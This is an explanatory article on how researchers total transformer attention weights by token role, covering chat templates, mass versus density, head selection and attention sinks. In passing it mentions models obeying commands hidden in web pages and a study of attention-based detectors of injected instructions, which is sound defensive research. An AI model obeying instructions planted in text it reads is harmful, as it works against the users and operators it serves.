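# Measuring what transformer models attend to, by token role and repetition

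## What an attention matrix contains

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token. To do that, it has to combine information from different places in the text, which it does through attention. For each token, attention produces a set of attention weights, numbers between zero and one that give the share each visible token contributes. Researchers can record these weights while a model runs and arrange them in a grid called the attention matrix.

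People look at attention matrices to find out which parts of the text a model was drawing on, for example when a chatbot drifts away from its instructions halfway through a conversation, or when a model that operates software tools obeys a command hidden in a web page. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of the design. But a single input produces millions of attention weights, too many to read one by one, so people add them up, for instance by who wrote the tokens or by how far back the tokens are. Since 2019, researchers have argued over versions of the question of what such sums tell us about the model's behaviour.

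### Layers and the residual stream

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each vector had 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads the current vectors and adds its results to them. The vector at each position is therefore a running total of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

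Each layer of a standard transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, and an attention part, which is the only part that moves information from one position to another. So if a system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of a chat) affects a reply thousands of tokens later, its influence must have passed through attention. This is probably the best reason to study attention weights.

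However, information can move between tokens in several steps. Suppose that in layer 5 the fourth token picks up information from the first, and that in layer 10 the ninth token attends to the fourth. Information from the first token may now have reached the ninth, but the layer 10 matrix shows only attention to the fourth. Elhage and colleagues similarly observe that part of the residual stream at a position is often reserved for information about other tokens. Attending to a position deep in the network is therefore different from attending to the word at that position.

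### One head, step by step

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each compute their own attention matrix. A head first multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector for that position. Loosely, the query describes what information is relevant to the position, the key describes what information is available there, and the value is the information copied if another position attends to it.

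The head then compares queries with keys. For the token at position $i$ and an earlier token at position $j$, it takes the dot product of query $i$ and key $j$ (the sum of the products of their matching entries) and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The division is meant to help training. If the entries in both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. The 2017 model's keys have 64 entries, so without the division its scores would typically be about 8 above or below zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the next step into a range where the model can hardly learn. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1.

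A language model must not look ahead at the tokens it has to predict. The head enforces this with a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever the key position comes after the query position. Finally, the head applies the softmax function to each token's scores. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so every weight is positive or zero and the weights add up to one. Minus infinity turns into exactly zero. With all queries, keys and value vectors stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the mask applied before the softmax, the head computes

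$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{result} = AV$$

Each row of the attention matrix $A$ is a query position, the token that attends, and each column is a key position, the token attended to. Here is an invented example for the four tokens of "The cat was hungry".

| | The | cat | was | hungry | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
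| **cat** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **was** | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **hungry** | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

To compute the last row, suppose the query of "hungry" is (2, 0, 1, 0) and the key of "cat" is (1, 3, 2, 0). Their dot product is 4, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a score of 2. Suppose the scores for "The", "was" and "hungry" are 1, 0 and 1. The exponentials of the four scores, in text order, are 2.72, 7.39, 1.00 and 2.72, which sum to 13.83. The weight on "cat" is 7.39 divided by 13.83, or 0.53.

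Three consequences of this arithmetic matter when adding up weights. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is always a single 1. A head also cannot attend to nothing, because each row must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful. In practice, much of the spare weight goes to attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive a large share regardless of their meaning. Finally, the weights are relative. If the text had contained one more earlier token with a score of 2, the weight on "cat" would have dropped from 0.53 to 0.35, even though the match between "hungry" and "cat" would have been the same.

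Column sums, unlike row sums, can vary. Here the column for "The" sums to 2.60 and the column for "was" to only 0.16. Part of that gap comes from the mask, which lets all four tokens attend to "The" but only two attend to "was".

The head uses these weights to combine the value vectors. Its result for "hungry" is 0.20 times the value vector of "The", plus 0.53 times that of "cat", and so on. The head multiplies this mixture by one more learned matrix and adds it to the residual stream at "hungry". Vaswani and colleagues describe joining the heads' results end to end before that last multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as letting each head add its own contribution independently. They also stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. Queries and keys determine where it attends, while the value vectors and the final matrix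 determine what it copies. The attention matrix shows only where the head attends.

The dot product does not itself depend on word order. Models get this from position information, which Vaswani and colleagues added to the token vectors as sine and cosine waves. They expected these waves to make it easy for a head to attend by relative position. Some heads do attend a fixed number of tokens back. Others, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues identified in small models, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

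### Many matrices for every input

A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer produces $L \times H$ attention matrices for each input. Meta's LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 matrices. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each matrix has about 500,000 weights on or below the diagonal, for a total of roughly half a billion.

Any statement that "the model attends to X" is a summary that depends on which layers and heads someone included, which rows they read, and how they combined the numbers. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked how much attention a chatbot pays to its system prompt as a conversation goes on. Their curves come from a single head, the 11th in the 24th layer of LLaMA2-7B. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared methods for detecting malicious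 instructions in a model's input. For the attention-based method, they used a small set of test sentences to pick 19 heads in one model and 12 in another, and read only the last row of each matrix, which is the row for the last token before the model's reply.

Both choices are reasonable, but they measure different things, and neither is the definitive measure of the model's attention. Averaging over all heads isn't either. If one head puts 0.9 of its attention on the system prompt and another puts 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as for two heads that each put 0.5 there. The first pair might include a head that specialises in instructions, which the average would hide.

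### How a conversation becomes one sequence

Each row and column of an attention matrix corresponds to a token, with no label for who is speaking. To measure how much attention goes to the user's words, one has to know which tokens are the user's. That depends on how the software prepares a chat. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running open models, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the list of messages into that sequence, with special tokens to mark who is speaking and where a turn ends.

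In one of the guide's examples, a system message tells the bot to talk like a pirate, and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template for the model Zephyr-7B turns this into a system marker, the pirate instruction, an end marker, a user marker, the question, another end marker, and an assistant marker. Because the text ends with the assistant marker, the model continues it by writing a reply. Without that marker, according to the guide, the model may continue the user's message instead.

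Every token in the sequence now has a token role. The pirate instruction is system text, the question is user text, and the reply is assistant text. If the model had called a calculator or a search engine, the result would have been added to the sequence as tool output. The markers are template tokens, which belong to no speaker, but the model can attend to them like any other token.

The markers differ between model families, and even between models built on the same base model, such as Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mistral's template, unlike Zephyr's, puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message and has no opening marker for the assistant. Templates can also insert text that neither the user nor the model wrote. In an example from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the assistant's turn opens with an empty reasoning block, which consists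 of an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) documents the markers of several open model families, including Gemma-3, which has no native system or tool role. Gemma-3's template turns a system message into a user turn and drops a tool message. Comparing "attention to the system prompt" between Gemma-3 and a Qwen model would therefore mean comparing text with different markers around it. Attention to tool output could not be compared, because the template removes that text from Gemma-3's input.

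Models seem to respond to how a text is presented as well as to its content, so grouping tokens by role is more than a convenience for the person counting them. Chen and colleagues planted a wrong arithmetic claim in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 16.7% of 30 tasks. When they repeated the same claim in a system message, inside a block tagged as memory, the model rejected it in 70%. Repeating it within the model's own reasoning raised the rate to only 23.3%, so repetition doesn't explain the increase. The wording of the tag explains much of the increase, since a nonsense tag in the same system role produced a rate of only 30%. It is less clear how much of the response comes from the formal role.

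Researchers can also draw finer boundaries than the template does. In Gupta and Tembey's experiments, the trusted task and the untrusted document are in the same user turn. They recorded where each began and ended in the text, mapped those boundaries onto tokens, and checked that the selected tokens decoded to the intended words. A boundary error of a few tokens would include template markers or text from another source in the total.

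### Access to the matrices

To read attention weights, researchers must run the model where they can inspect its internal values. Companies that sell access to closed models don't offer this. Chen and colleagues note that the interfaces they used for such models don't even show how the provider turns messages into tokens. Outside researchers therefore study attention matrices in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

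Attention matrices are often missing from a model's output because the fastest ways of computing attention avoid storing them, due to their size. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one matrix for 8,192 tokens takes 134 MB at two bytes per entry, and a layer with 32 heads needs 4.3 GB. The matrices for all 1,024 heads of a model shaped like LLaMA2-7B would take about 137 GB.

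*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a way around this. The method splits the query, key and value vectors into blocks small enough for the graphics chip's fast memory and processes them one at a time. Softmax needs the sum over a whole row to produce any weight, so the method keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row and rescales the partial result whenever a new block changes them. The output is exact. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that the original method runs at two to four times the speed of optimised standard implementations, and *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025) notes that memory use now grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

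The scores still exist briefly inside each block but are then discarded. To see them, researchers switch to a slower implementation. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* lists the options in its library, including a plain matrix multiplication called "eager", and *Attention backends* shows how to choose one with a single setting when loading the model. Gupta and Tembey used eager attention for their attention-based detector so they could read the scores. Memory use is one reason to keep only a few rows or a running total, especially with the long inputs that agents produce.

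In some recent models, only some layers have softmax attention matrices, and no setting changes this. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models that Gupta and Tembey tested, has 40 layers. According to Qwen's description of the architecture, they repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer. The earlier Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses the same pattern. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which carries forward a compressed memory of the earlier text instead of giving each earlier token its own softmax weight. Only the ten softmax layers, with 16 heads each, have attention matrices of the kind described above, for a total of 160. The other thirty layers also carry information between positions, so the system prompt's instructions may have reached the reply through them even if the prompt receives little attention in the 160 matrices.

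## Adding up attention by token role

Once every token has a role, the simplest way to summarize the attention weights is to add them up by role. For a given attending token, this means adding up its weights on the system prompt, then its weights on the user's text, and so on. The sum for a group of tokens is that group's attention mass. Each row of the attention matrix sums to one, so if the groups cover every token exactly once, their masses also sum to one and can be read as percentages.

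The procedure has four steps:

1. Label every token in the sequence with a role. Template tokens and the first token need a label too.
2. Choose the query positions, which are the rows of the matrix to read. These are often the rows of the model's answer.
3. In each of those rows, in every head and layer, sum the weights that go to each role.
4. Average the sums over the rows, heads and layers.

In symbols, let $A_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ be the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. Let $R$ be the set of positions with a given role and $I$ the set of chosen rows. The attention mass of the role is

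$$M_R = \frac{1}{|I|\,L\,H}\sum_{i \in I}\;\sum_{l=1}^{L}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \in R} A_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

*RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies almost exactly this formula to models that accept images, which turn each image into a run of tokens in the same sequence as the text. Its four groups are the system prompt, the image, the question and the answer. It computes the masses separately for each answer token instead of averaging over rows, and so can plot how they change as the answer grows. One of its two models, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, has a system mass of exactly zero throughout because it has no default system prompt, so the zero isn't evidence of how the model treats instructions.

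### A row of ten tokens

Here is an invented row from one head. The sequence has ten tokens: a first token that acts as an attention sink, three tokens of system prompt, four of user text and two of the assistant's reply. The row holds the tenth token's attention weights, so the last weight is its attention to itself.

| Role | Weights | Mass | Tokens | Density | Ratio to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
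| First token | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| System | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| User | 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Assistant | 0.04, 0.06 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The user's text gets 2.4 times as much attention mass as the assistant's, but it also has twice as many tokens. Dividing each group's mass by its number of tokens gives its attention density, which is only 1.2 times as high for the user's text.

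The last column divides each density by the uniform baseline of 0.1, which is the attention each of the ten tokens would get if the head spread its attention evenly. This ratio shows how far each role is above or below the baseline, and it equals the role's share of the attention divided by its share of the tokens. The user's text gets 24% of the attention and is 40% of the tokens, so its ratio is 0.6.

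All three ordinary roles have ratios below 1 because the first token takes 0.60 of the attention, which leaves an average of 0.044 for each of the other nine tokens. The user's tokens get more than that average, and the system tokens get less than half of it. This is one reason why some researchers remove the sink before they compare roles.

### Mass or density

Mass is the better measure of how much of a head's mixture comes from the user's text, ignoring differences in the size of value vectors. A long document can make up most of the mixture even if each of its tokens gets very little attention. Density is the better measure of whether the head gives more attention, per token, to the user's tokens than to other tokens.

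The choice can make a big difference when the groups have very different lengths, as they do in agents. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how models that search the web divide their attention between their own earlier reasoning and the pages and search results they retrieved, which the paper calls observations. Reasoning got 53.7% of the attention, about twice the 25.6% that observations got. But observations made up over 85% of the content tokens by the end of a search. If reasoning made up at most the other 15%, its density was at least about 12 times as high. This is a rough estimate because the attention and token figures come from different sets of runs. Adjusting for length widens the gap between the two roles here, although it narrowed the gap in the ten-token row.

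Length also matters when one group grows during the measurement. In *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure whether a model relies on the image or the text at each step of an answer. The number of image tokens stays fixed while the text gets longer with every step, so they divide the density of the image tokens by the density of the text tokens.

However, the ratio can move in the opposite direction from the mass. Suppose a sequence starts with 100 image tokens that get 20% of the attention and 100 text tokens that get 80%. The ratio of attention per image token to attention per text token is 0.25. Later there are 400 text tokens, which get 90%, and the image gets 10%. The image's share has halved, but the ratio has risen to 0.44 because the text's attention is now spread over four times as many tokens. Whether attention appears to shift towards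 or away from the image therefore depends on which measure you report. Because the ratio's level varies between images and contexts, Kang and colleagues compare each step with the first step of the current phase of reasoning instead of using a fixed cut-off.

Ratios are also lopsided. If one group has eight times the density of another, the ratio is 8 or 0.125, depending on which group comes first. This makes averages of ratios misleading. If one head has a ratio of 8 and another has a ratio of 0.125, their preferences are equal and opposite, but the average ratio is about 4. The natural logarithms of the two ratios are 2.08 and −2.08, which average to zero.

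Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, use a log-ratio of this kind. They study conversations in which the user reveals a task bit by bit and the model commits to assumptions too early. Their measure, the Self-Anchor Attention Ratio, is

$$\mathrm{SAAR}_l = \log\frac{\bar{A}_l(\text{user evidence}) + \epsilon}{\bar{A}_l(\text{assistant commitments}) + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{A}_l$ is the average attention that answer tokens pay to a group in layer $l$. Positive values mean denser attention to the user's evidence. Applied to whole roles in the ten-token row, and ignoring $\epsilon$, the formula gives log(0.06/0.05), or 0.18.

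The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it can distort the log-ratio when densities are small. In a text of a few thousand tokens, densities of 0.0006 and 0.0005 are realistic. Their log-ratio is 0.18, but adding an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 to each lowers it to 0.06. The constant therefore has to be much smaller than the densities, and readers need to know its value.

### Strategy-relevant attention

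A density can also be hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024) asked Llama models to support a distressed user by following a specific strategy, such as offering a different perspective. They noticed that the replies became more generic as conversations went on, and suspected the models were paying less attention to the strategy. To test this, they defined strategy-relevant attention (SRA) as the average weight from a response token to a token of the strategy text, over all heads and layers. SRA is therefore a density for one part of the prompt, averaged over the whole response.

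For Llama-2-7B-chat with the standard prompt, the logarithm of the average attention weight on a strategy token was −7.294, and the model followed the strategy in 14.4% of cases. After fine-tuning to follow strategies, the logarithm was −6.126 and the success rate was 93.3%. If these are natural logarithms, the average weight rose roughly threefold, from about 0.0007 to 0.0022.

Higher SRA mostly went with better adherence, but the relationship is loose. Madani and colleagues also moved nearly all of the conversation into the system message, ahead of the strategy, without changing the original model. This produced an SRA of −6.112, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's, but a success rate of only 76.5%. With Llama-3-8B, several prompts had lower SRA than others but higher success rates. Part of the fine-tuned models' lead may come from the scoring, because a classifier decided which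 strategy each response used, and the researchers trained it on the same dataset as those models.

Text length is a bigger difficulty. An even spread of attention gives each token 0.002 in a 500-token text and 0.001 in a 1,000-token text, so the logarithm falls by 0.69 even if the strategy's attention relative to an even spread stays the same. SRA should therefore tend to fall as a conversation gets longer. Comparing prompts at the same point in the same conversation largely avoids this problem, but comparing early turns with late ones requires the ratio to uniform.

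### Which tokens form a group

Labelling tokens by role takes judgement, especially for template tokens. Suppose that in the ten-token row, the user token with a weight of 0.08 is the marker that ends the user's turn. Giving template tokens their own group lowers the user's mass from 0.24 to 0.16 and its density to 0.053, almost the same as the assistant's. Dropping the marker altogether leaves masses that sum to 0.92, and the analyst must decide whether to rescale them to one.

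The role assigned to the first token matters even more. Counting it as system text would have raised the system's mass from 0.06 to 0.66 and moved its density from the lowest of the three ordinary roles to the highest. Leng and colleagues state that attention to their four groups sums to one at every step, so the first token and each chat marker must belong to one of the four.

Sometimes the groups overlap, so the numbers aren't shares of a whole. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time, so they must constantly decide whether to talk. The paper compares attention in a model trained with DuplexPO, a method that rewards good timing, with attention in Moshi 7B, an earlier open model. Padding positions are those where the model is silent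 or waiting.

| Where attention goes | Moshi 7B (%) | DuplexPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 70.2 | 14.5 |
| First four positions | 74.2 | 37.9 |
| Padding | 28.0 | 77.5 |
| Real text | 1.8 | 22.5 |
| The 16 most recent tokens | 13.5 | 33.4 |

The columns sum to 187.7% and 185.8% because the categories overlap. The first position is also one of the first four, and the 16 most recent tokens can be padding or real text. Each row is therefore a separate measurement, not a share of one total.

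The columns are also hard to compare because the two models' categories seem to have different boundaries. For DuplexPO, padding and real text add up to exactly 100%, so one of them must include the first position. For Moshi, they add up to 29.8%, and the first position accounts for the other 70.2%. If DuplexPO's first position counts as real text, the rest of its real text gets 8.0%, not 22.5%. That is still more than Moshi's 1.8%, but the difference is much smaller than it looks.

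Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that DuplexPO attends less to the first token and more to real text, recent context and padding. They present the figures as supporting evidence about how the model uses context, and caution that the figures don't prove how it learned its timing. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the training method, because DuplexPO builds on a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

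*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits a driving model's input into three non-overlapping groups: image tokens, prompt tokens and tokens the model has already generated. When the model reasoned before deciding, image tokens received 17.96% of the attention, prompt tokens 34.58% and generated tokens 47.46%. In a version that decided first and explained afterwards, the shares were 30.15%, 47.27% and 22.59%.

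Even with clean groups, such shares can be misleading. The second model decided before writing its explanation, so it had less generated text to attend to, and the image's share would probably have risen for that reason alone. Comparing the image with the prompt avoids this problem, since both are present from the start. The ratio of the image's attention mass to the prompt's was 0.52 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so some shift towards the image remains.

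Groups can also be finer than roles. For their search agents, Zhang and colleagues divided attention by role and by how long ago the text appeared, which gives a small matrix with reasoning and observations as the rows and past turns as the columns. Because some searches take many more turns than others, they grouped turns by relative position, so the most recent tenth might be one turn in a short search and ten in a long one. Of the attention to observations, 65% went to that most recent tenth, which the overall figure of 25.6% does not show.

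### Which rows to read

The causal mask raises early text's share of attention in any average over all rows, because more tokens can attend to it. In the earlier ten-token example, suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available in each row. Averaged over all ten rows, the first token gets 29% of the attention and the two assistant tokens get 3% between them. In the last row alone, the first token gets 10% and the assistant tokens get 20% between them.

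Most studies of chat models therefore analyze only the attention rows for answer tokens, but a similar effect appears within the answer. Suppose a model with perfectly even attention reads a prompt of 100 tokens and writes an answer of 100 tokens. The prompt gets 99% of the attention at the first answer token, 50% at the last, and 69% on average over the answer. The prompt's share falls steadily even though the model never favors any token. Leng and colleagues report that attention to the image falls as the answer grows. Some of that fall is expected, and comparing the results with a uniform baseline would show how much.

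Reading a single row avoids the averaging but makes the result depend on one token. "Attention at the first answer token" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the row that produces that token or to the token's own row. The model produces the first answer token from the row of the last prompt token, which in many chat templates is part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The first answer token's own row produces the second answer token. Gupta and Tembey's detector reads the row before the reply, while Zhang and colleagues say they measure attention at the first token of each reasoning step.

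### Layers, heads and what averages hide

Attention to a role can change a lot with depth. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training*, measured attention in each layer of a model that both interprets and generates images. When the model interpreted an image, the image tokens got about 30% of the attention in the first layer and less than 10% in the middle and late layers. An average over all layers would be closer to the later figure, hiding the higher attention in the early layers, where the model seems to take in most of the image.

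Averaging over heads can hide which heads specialise and when they change. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, of which 20 give the system prompt 80% of their attention and the other 1,004 give it 5%. The average is 6.5%. If the 20 heads drop to 20% late in a conversation and the others don't change, the average falls to 5.3%. If those 20 heads are what keeps the model following its instructions, an important change would appear as a drop of about one percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

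One remedy is to measure only selected heads, as Gupta and Tembey did. This can be circular if the same texts are used to select the heads and measure them, because among a thousand heads, some will show almost any pattern on a small set of examples by chance. Researchers therefore need to select heads on one set of texts and measure them on another. Even then, the selected heads don't represent the model as a whole. Another remedy is to keep all the heads but show how they vary, for instance with a map of one value per head or with the highest and lowest tenths alongside the average. This takes more space, but researchers don't need to know in advance which heads matter.

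Sums hide variation within a group in much the same way. Suppose one word in a 1,000-token document gets 10% of a head's attention and the other 999 tokens get 0.01% each. The document's mass is 20% and its density is 0.0002, but neither figure shows that half of that attention goes to one word. The maximum weight, 0.10, reveals this concentration. It is useful for finding a single instruction in a long text, but it leaves out all the other weights, and longer texts have more chances to contain a high value. If different heads give their highest weights to different words, averaging the heads before taking the maximum will lower those peaks.

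Zhang and colleagues found that attention to reasoning rises again for the oldest turns, to about 4%. They consider an attention sink an unlikely explanation because they summed attention over whole segments instead of looking at individual tokens. But a segment's sum includes any sink inside it. The maximum weight in the segment, or the individual token weights, would be a better test.

### What a report needs to state

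Published measures differ on nearly all of these choices.

| Source | Groups | Rows | Layers | Adjusts for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | System, image, question, answer | Each answer token | Averaged, and one by one | No |
| Lin, Zhou and colleagues | Image, prompt, generated text | The decision | Averaged | No |
| Chen, Zhuang and colleagues | System, image, instruction, output | All tokens | One by one | No |
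| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning and observations, by past turn | First token of each reasoning step | Averaged | No |
| Madani and colleagues | Strategy text | Whole response | Averaged | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | Image, text | Each generated token | Averaged | Yes |
| Lin, Liu and colleagues | User evidence, assistant commitments | Answer tokens | One by one | Yes |

At a minimum, researchers should name the model and its chat template, define each group, and state which groups, if any, include the first token and the template tokens. They should specify the rows, layers and heads they used, and explain how they chose the heads if they didn't use them all. If they report ratios, they should also state whether they averaged before or after dividing.

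Printed formulas help readers see how attention was added up, but they can contain small errors, so it is useful to release the code as well. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues' formula adds up the attention from every token without dividing by the number of tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the groups would sum to 1,000, although the paper describes the result as a fraction and reports percentages. The formula for SRA sums over every strategy token from the first to the last but divides by the difference between their positions, which is one less than the number of tokens. For a strategy text of 20 tokens, this makes the result about 5% too high.

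The number of tokens in each group and in the whole sequence is probably the most useful addition and the easiest to report. With these counts, readers can convert a single row's attention mass into a density or a ratio to uniform attention. For an average over many rows, they need the counts at each row, because the groups grow as the model generates tokens.

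## Attention sinks and how they distort the totals

In the ten-token row, the first token received 60% of the attention. That figure is invented but realistic, because in many language models the first token gets around half of all attention, almost regardless of which word or symbol it is. Totals by role therefore depend heavily on how the analyst treats that token.

### How researchers found them

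Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to make chatbots run indefinitely. A model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and this store grows with every token. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but the models the researchers tested broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of the store.

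They measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so performance depended on having tokens in those positions much more than on what the tokens meant.

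Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each and measured how much attention the last token gave the first. In most layers above the bottom two, the first token often received more than half of that attention, compared with the 0.02% it would have received from an even spread. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many newer models.

### Sink mass and sink rate

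The simplest measure of a sink is its attention mass, averaged over the rows, heads and layers. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, define sink mass for a text of $T$ tokens as

$$\text{sink mass} = \frac{1}{LH(T-1)}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A_{i1}^{(l,h)}$$

where $L$ counts only the layers with softmax attention. The sum over $i$ starts at 2 because the first row is always a single 1, whatever the model. In the matrix for "The cat was hungry", the average weight on "The" is 0.65 over all four rows but 0.53 without the first.

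Skipping the first row doesn't remove the whole effect of the mask, because the second token has only two tokens to attend to, the third has three, and so on. In a text of 160 tokens, even attention gives the first token an average of 0.029 over rows 2 to 160. A sink mass of 0.5 is about 17 times that level, which is still a very strong sink. Rizwan and colleagues describe a sink mass near 0.5 as roughly eighty times the even level because they write that a model with even attention would score close to $1/T$, or about 0.006 for this length. That is the even level for the last row only.

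In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) reduce the problem by using only the rows for the second half of each text. In their 40-token texts, evenly spread attention would give the first token an average of 0.034 over those rows, but they measured 0.563.

A different measure counts heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, first compute each head's average attention to the first token, $\alpha^{(l,h)}$. The sink rate is the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

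$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\left[\alpha^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\right]$$

The bold 1 equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.3, the sink rate was 77% in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Training the LLaMA models to chat hardly changed the rate. In LLaMA3-8B, the rate was 91% when the input was random tokens, but the sink disappeared when the input was a single repeated token.

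Gu and colleagues include the first row in each head's average. This matters little for the 64-token texts they recommend, where it adds at most 0.016, but it can produce false sinks in short texts. In a nine-token text, a head with perfectly even attention has an average of 0.31 and would count as a sink head.

The choice of threshold matters more. For Llama 3.1 8B, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a sink rate of 94% with a threshold of 0.3, while *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports 46% with a threshold of 0.8. The two papers used different texts, but most of the gap probably comes from the threshold.

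Readers can also mistake a sink rate for a sink mass. Barbero and colleagues write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token. This seems to be based on a sink rate of 78%, meaning that 78% of heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The sink mass could then be anywhere from about 63% to 96%. Sink mass is more useful for role totals because it is on the same scale as the other masses.

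### Why sinks form

The simplest explanation, from Xiao and colleagues, is that softmax forces a head to put its spare weight somewhere. The first token is a natural place for it because every later token can attend to it. BERT offers a rough check because it has no causal mask. Every token can attend to every other, so the first has no such advantage. In the example Xiao and colleagues show, most of BERT's layers put the excess attention on the separator token instead.

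Gu and colleagues tested the role of softmax more directly by training models with sigmoid attention, which turns each score into a weight separately and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. No sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters. This is good evidence that forcing the weights to sum to one contributes to sinks.

Letting attention weights sum to less than one doesn't always stop a model from depending on its first tokens. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with 1 added to the denominator of softmax, which lets a head's weights sum to less than one. Its perplexity was still 29,214 when they dropped the first tokens, compared with 19.90 when they kept just one. One possible reason is that 1 is tiny compared with the sum of a thousand exponentials, so adding it has little effect unless all of a head's scores are far below zero.

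The softmax argument also doesn't explain why heads would so often have nothing useful to attend to. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that opens every text. That special token has a very small value vector, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The head behaves like an if-else rule that copies something only after an apostrophe. If many heads are this specialized, most of them will be idle at most tokens, and the first token will get a large share of the total attention.

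Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads benefit the model as a whole. Attention layers mix information from different tokens, and repeated mixing can make the vectors at different positions so similar that later layers can barely distinguish them. Sinks would slow this down. If so, they should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

Both predictions held up. The researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on the shortest pieces and much more common in those trained on long ones, even though the models predicted text about equally well. In the Llama 3.1 family, the sink rate rose from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In another test, the researchers changed a single word in a prompt for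 Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected the vectors at other positions much more when they removed the opening token, which also removed the sink.

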